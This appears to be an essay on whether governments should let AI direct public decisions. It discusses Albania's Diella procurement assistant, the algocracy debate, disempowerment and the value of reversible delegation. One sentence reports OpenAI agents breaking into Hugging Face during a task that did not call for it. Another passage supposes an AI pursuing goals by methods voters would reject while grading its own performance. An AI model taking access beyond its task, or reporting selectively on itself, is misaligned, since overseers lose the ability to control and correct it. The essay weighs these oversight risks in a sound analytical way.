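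Diella's work has been more modest. It began as an assistant on the government's website, where it helps people obtain official documents. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* credits it with more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 stamped documents. A year after the appointment, its role in tenders was still unclear. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* quotes the head of the public procurement agency as saying that the project "is still in development". The specifications alone run to 450 pages, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. Rama wants the reform finished in 2027, NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports.

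The plan has also changed. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle some procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, people with concerns could check the process manually. He expected losing bidders to want to read every page before accepting that they had deserved to lose.

Prosecutors are investigating alleged bid-rigging at the state agency that built and runs Diella. El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this. It adds that the government never named a person with legal responsibility for Diella's decisions, and that the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

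The government set the goal here, and an impartial program might not achieve it. A corrupt official can write a tender so that only a friend's firm qualifies. If a ministry asks for laptops that weigh exactly 1.37 kg and only one supplier sells them, even an impartial program will award that supplier the contract. Diella's record does not yet show whether AI can award contracts well, because it is unclear whether Diella has awarded any.

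### The case for handing over

AI could make some decisions much better than human officials do. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges' decisions about whom to release before trial with an algorithm's predictions. They estimated that using the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing missed dates. This was a simulation on past cases, and judges may care about more than missed dates. But the gap is large enough to matter, because each unnecessary detention jails someone who could safely have stayed home.

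*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a truly aligned AI system could handle difficult problems better than people, who are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over to it "could be a grave mistake". It compares leaving big decisions to people once such a system exists with leaving them to a ten-year-old. It adds that people would not have to accept the results blindly, because everyone could have an AI adviser to represent their political interests.

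The argument also implies that AI direction could increase human control rather than reduce it. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, voters who have asked for shorter hospital queues at three elections and never got them have little control. A system that shortened the queues would increase their effective control, even if no voter or minister made any of the decisions along the way.

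The case for a handover depends on the AI being aligned. The critic would require strong evidence of deep alignment first, but does not say what evidence would be enough. AI companies cannot yet provide such evidence, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task that did not call for a break-in. An AI system running hospitals could also shorten queues for years using methods that voters would have rejected if they had understood them. Voters therefore gain control only if they can find out what the system is doing and change its goal.

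### Danaher and the threat of algocracy

The argument for letting AI direct social outcomes is mostly that it would produce better results. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher objects to rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", on other grounds. He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they are made. An algorithm may fail both conditions even if it produces better outcomes.

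His argument draws on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Even if a doctor knows best what her neighbours should eat, that gives her no authority to decide their meals. Other people can reasonably refuse to accept that she is the right expert, or that health matters more than pleasure. An AI system with an excellent record of predictions would be in the same position as the doctor.

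Danaher considers two kinds of response. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. They could instead accommodate algorithms, either by having people review them or by improving people's ability to follow the algorithms' reasoning. He doubts that either response would work well enough.

Voters can hold a minister to account without understanding everything the government does. Few people have read the tax code, and fewer could explain how a central bank forecasts inflation, but a minister can answer questions in parliament, and voters can dismiss her if they dislike the answers. How opaque an AI's decisions are also depends on what it produces. The AI Economist produces a table of tax rates, which a parliament could debate, amend and pass even if nobody could fully explain how the program found it. A system that set each household's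 tax separately would leave parliament with nothing to debate. Rama's change of plan suggests that governments also feel pressure to make decisions open to scrutiny, since losing bidders are unlikely to trust a decision they cannot check.

Self-government may be valuable even when it doesn't produce better results. Chin and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Bales that separates three ways AI could disempower people: by dominating them, by leaving them unable to get what they want, or by disenfranchising them. AI would disenfranchise people if it played the key role in determining humanity's future, which could happen even if everyone was rich and nobody was oppressed. John Stuart Mill objected to a benevolent despot on similar grounds in 1861, arguing that people under a ruler who managed everything perfectly would have no reason to think about public affairs and would become passive.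 How much weight this deserves depends on a person's values, and someone waiting in pain for an operation might gladly give up her share of self-government to have it sooner.

How hard a decision is to reverse matters whatever one's values. Suppose a city considers letting an AI system allocate its public housing for 50 years. The system has a 90% chance of improving matters by 10 points a year and a 10% chance of making them worse by 50 points a year. If the city can never go back, the expected gain is 50 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) = 200 points. If it can go back after one bad year, the expected gain is 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 50 = 445 points. Being able to reverse the decision is worth 245 points, more than the whole expected gain without it. The city should therefore be willing to give up to 4.9 points a year to keep enough trained staff to take over again. The calculation assumes that people would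 recognise a bad year, which is harder if the system also reports on its own performance.

### When less control is better

More human control is not always better, though people who want to keep direction can mistakenly assume it is. The philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged that assumption in 2022. In Chin and colleagues' summary, he argues that control can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile, and that its value varies. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI might also be wrong. Another philosopher, Vacek, replied in 2023 that people should have limited but considerable control over AI.

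Nyholm's comparison with slavery is strongest if some AI systems have interests of their own, which nobody has established, but his more general point does not depend on that. Robodebt's ministers had firm control of their software, and welfare recipients would have been better off if the ministers had had less. "Human control" always means control by particular people, so strengthening it may help a minister and harm everyone else.

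Direct control can also defeat its own purpose. A government that sets interest rates itself may cut them before an election and cause inflation afterwards. In 1997 Britain gave the Bank of England the power to set rates. The government still sets the inflation target, now 2%, and can change it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter. The law also lets the government take back the power to set rates in an emergency.

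### Ends for people, means for machines

The Bank of England suggests an arrangement that might satisfy both sides, in which people set and revise the goals while machines choose the means. Lange's planners would have worked this way, and the engineers who set Google's software to save energy did. The cooling software worked well because, as long as the servers stayed within their limits, its choice of means affected little that people cared about.

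Suppose a hospital operating theatre has a queue of 40 cataract patients, who need half an hour each, and 40 hip patients, who need two hours each. The health minister tells an AI system to minimise the average time until a patient's operation is complete.

| Order | Average for cataract patients | Average for hip patients | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataracts first | 10.25 hours | 61 hours | 35.6 hours |
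| Hips first | 90.25 hours | 41 hours | 65.6 hours |

Operating on the cataract patients first cuts the average wait by almost half, and no other order does better. In choosing this means to the minister's goal, the software has also decided that people with painful hips should wait behind people with cataracts. If an hour of waiting with a bad hip counts more than four times as much as an hour with a cataract, the hip patients should go first.

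The minister could correct this by adding a weight for pain, and others for patients who live alone or cannot work. But with 20 such considerations there are 190 pairs to weigh against each other, and few ministers have an opinion on all of them. In his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot settle their values before looking for policies, because they discover what they value by comparing actual policies. The minister may not realise that she cares about the order of operations until she sees the two rows of the table.

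Ends and means can therefore be only partly separated, and the separation works best when the goal is narrow and the side effects are few. For a broader goal, the system would have to show people several plans and who gains and loses from each, then let them revise the goal. This consultation takes time, which cancels some of the efficiency gain. It is practical for a new set of rules once a year, but not for a million separate decisions a day.

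A minister who sets goals for an AI system that manages queues also needs information about the queues from another source. If the system is the only source, the minister will tend to revise its goals in whatever direction its reports suggest. The Bank of England does not have this influence over the government, because a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures the inflation that the Bank is supposed to control.
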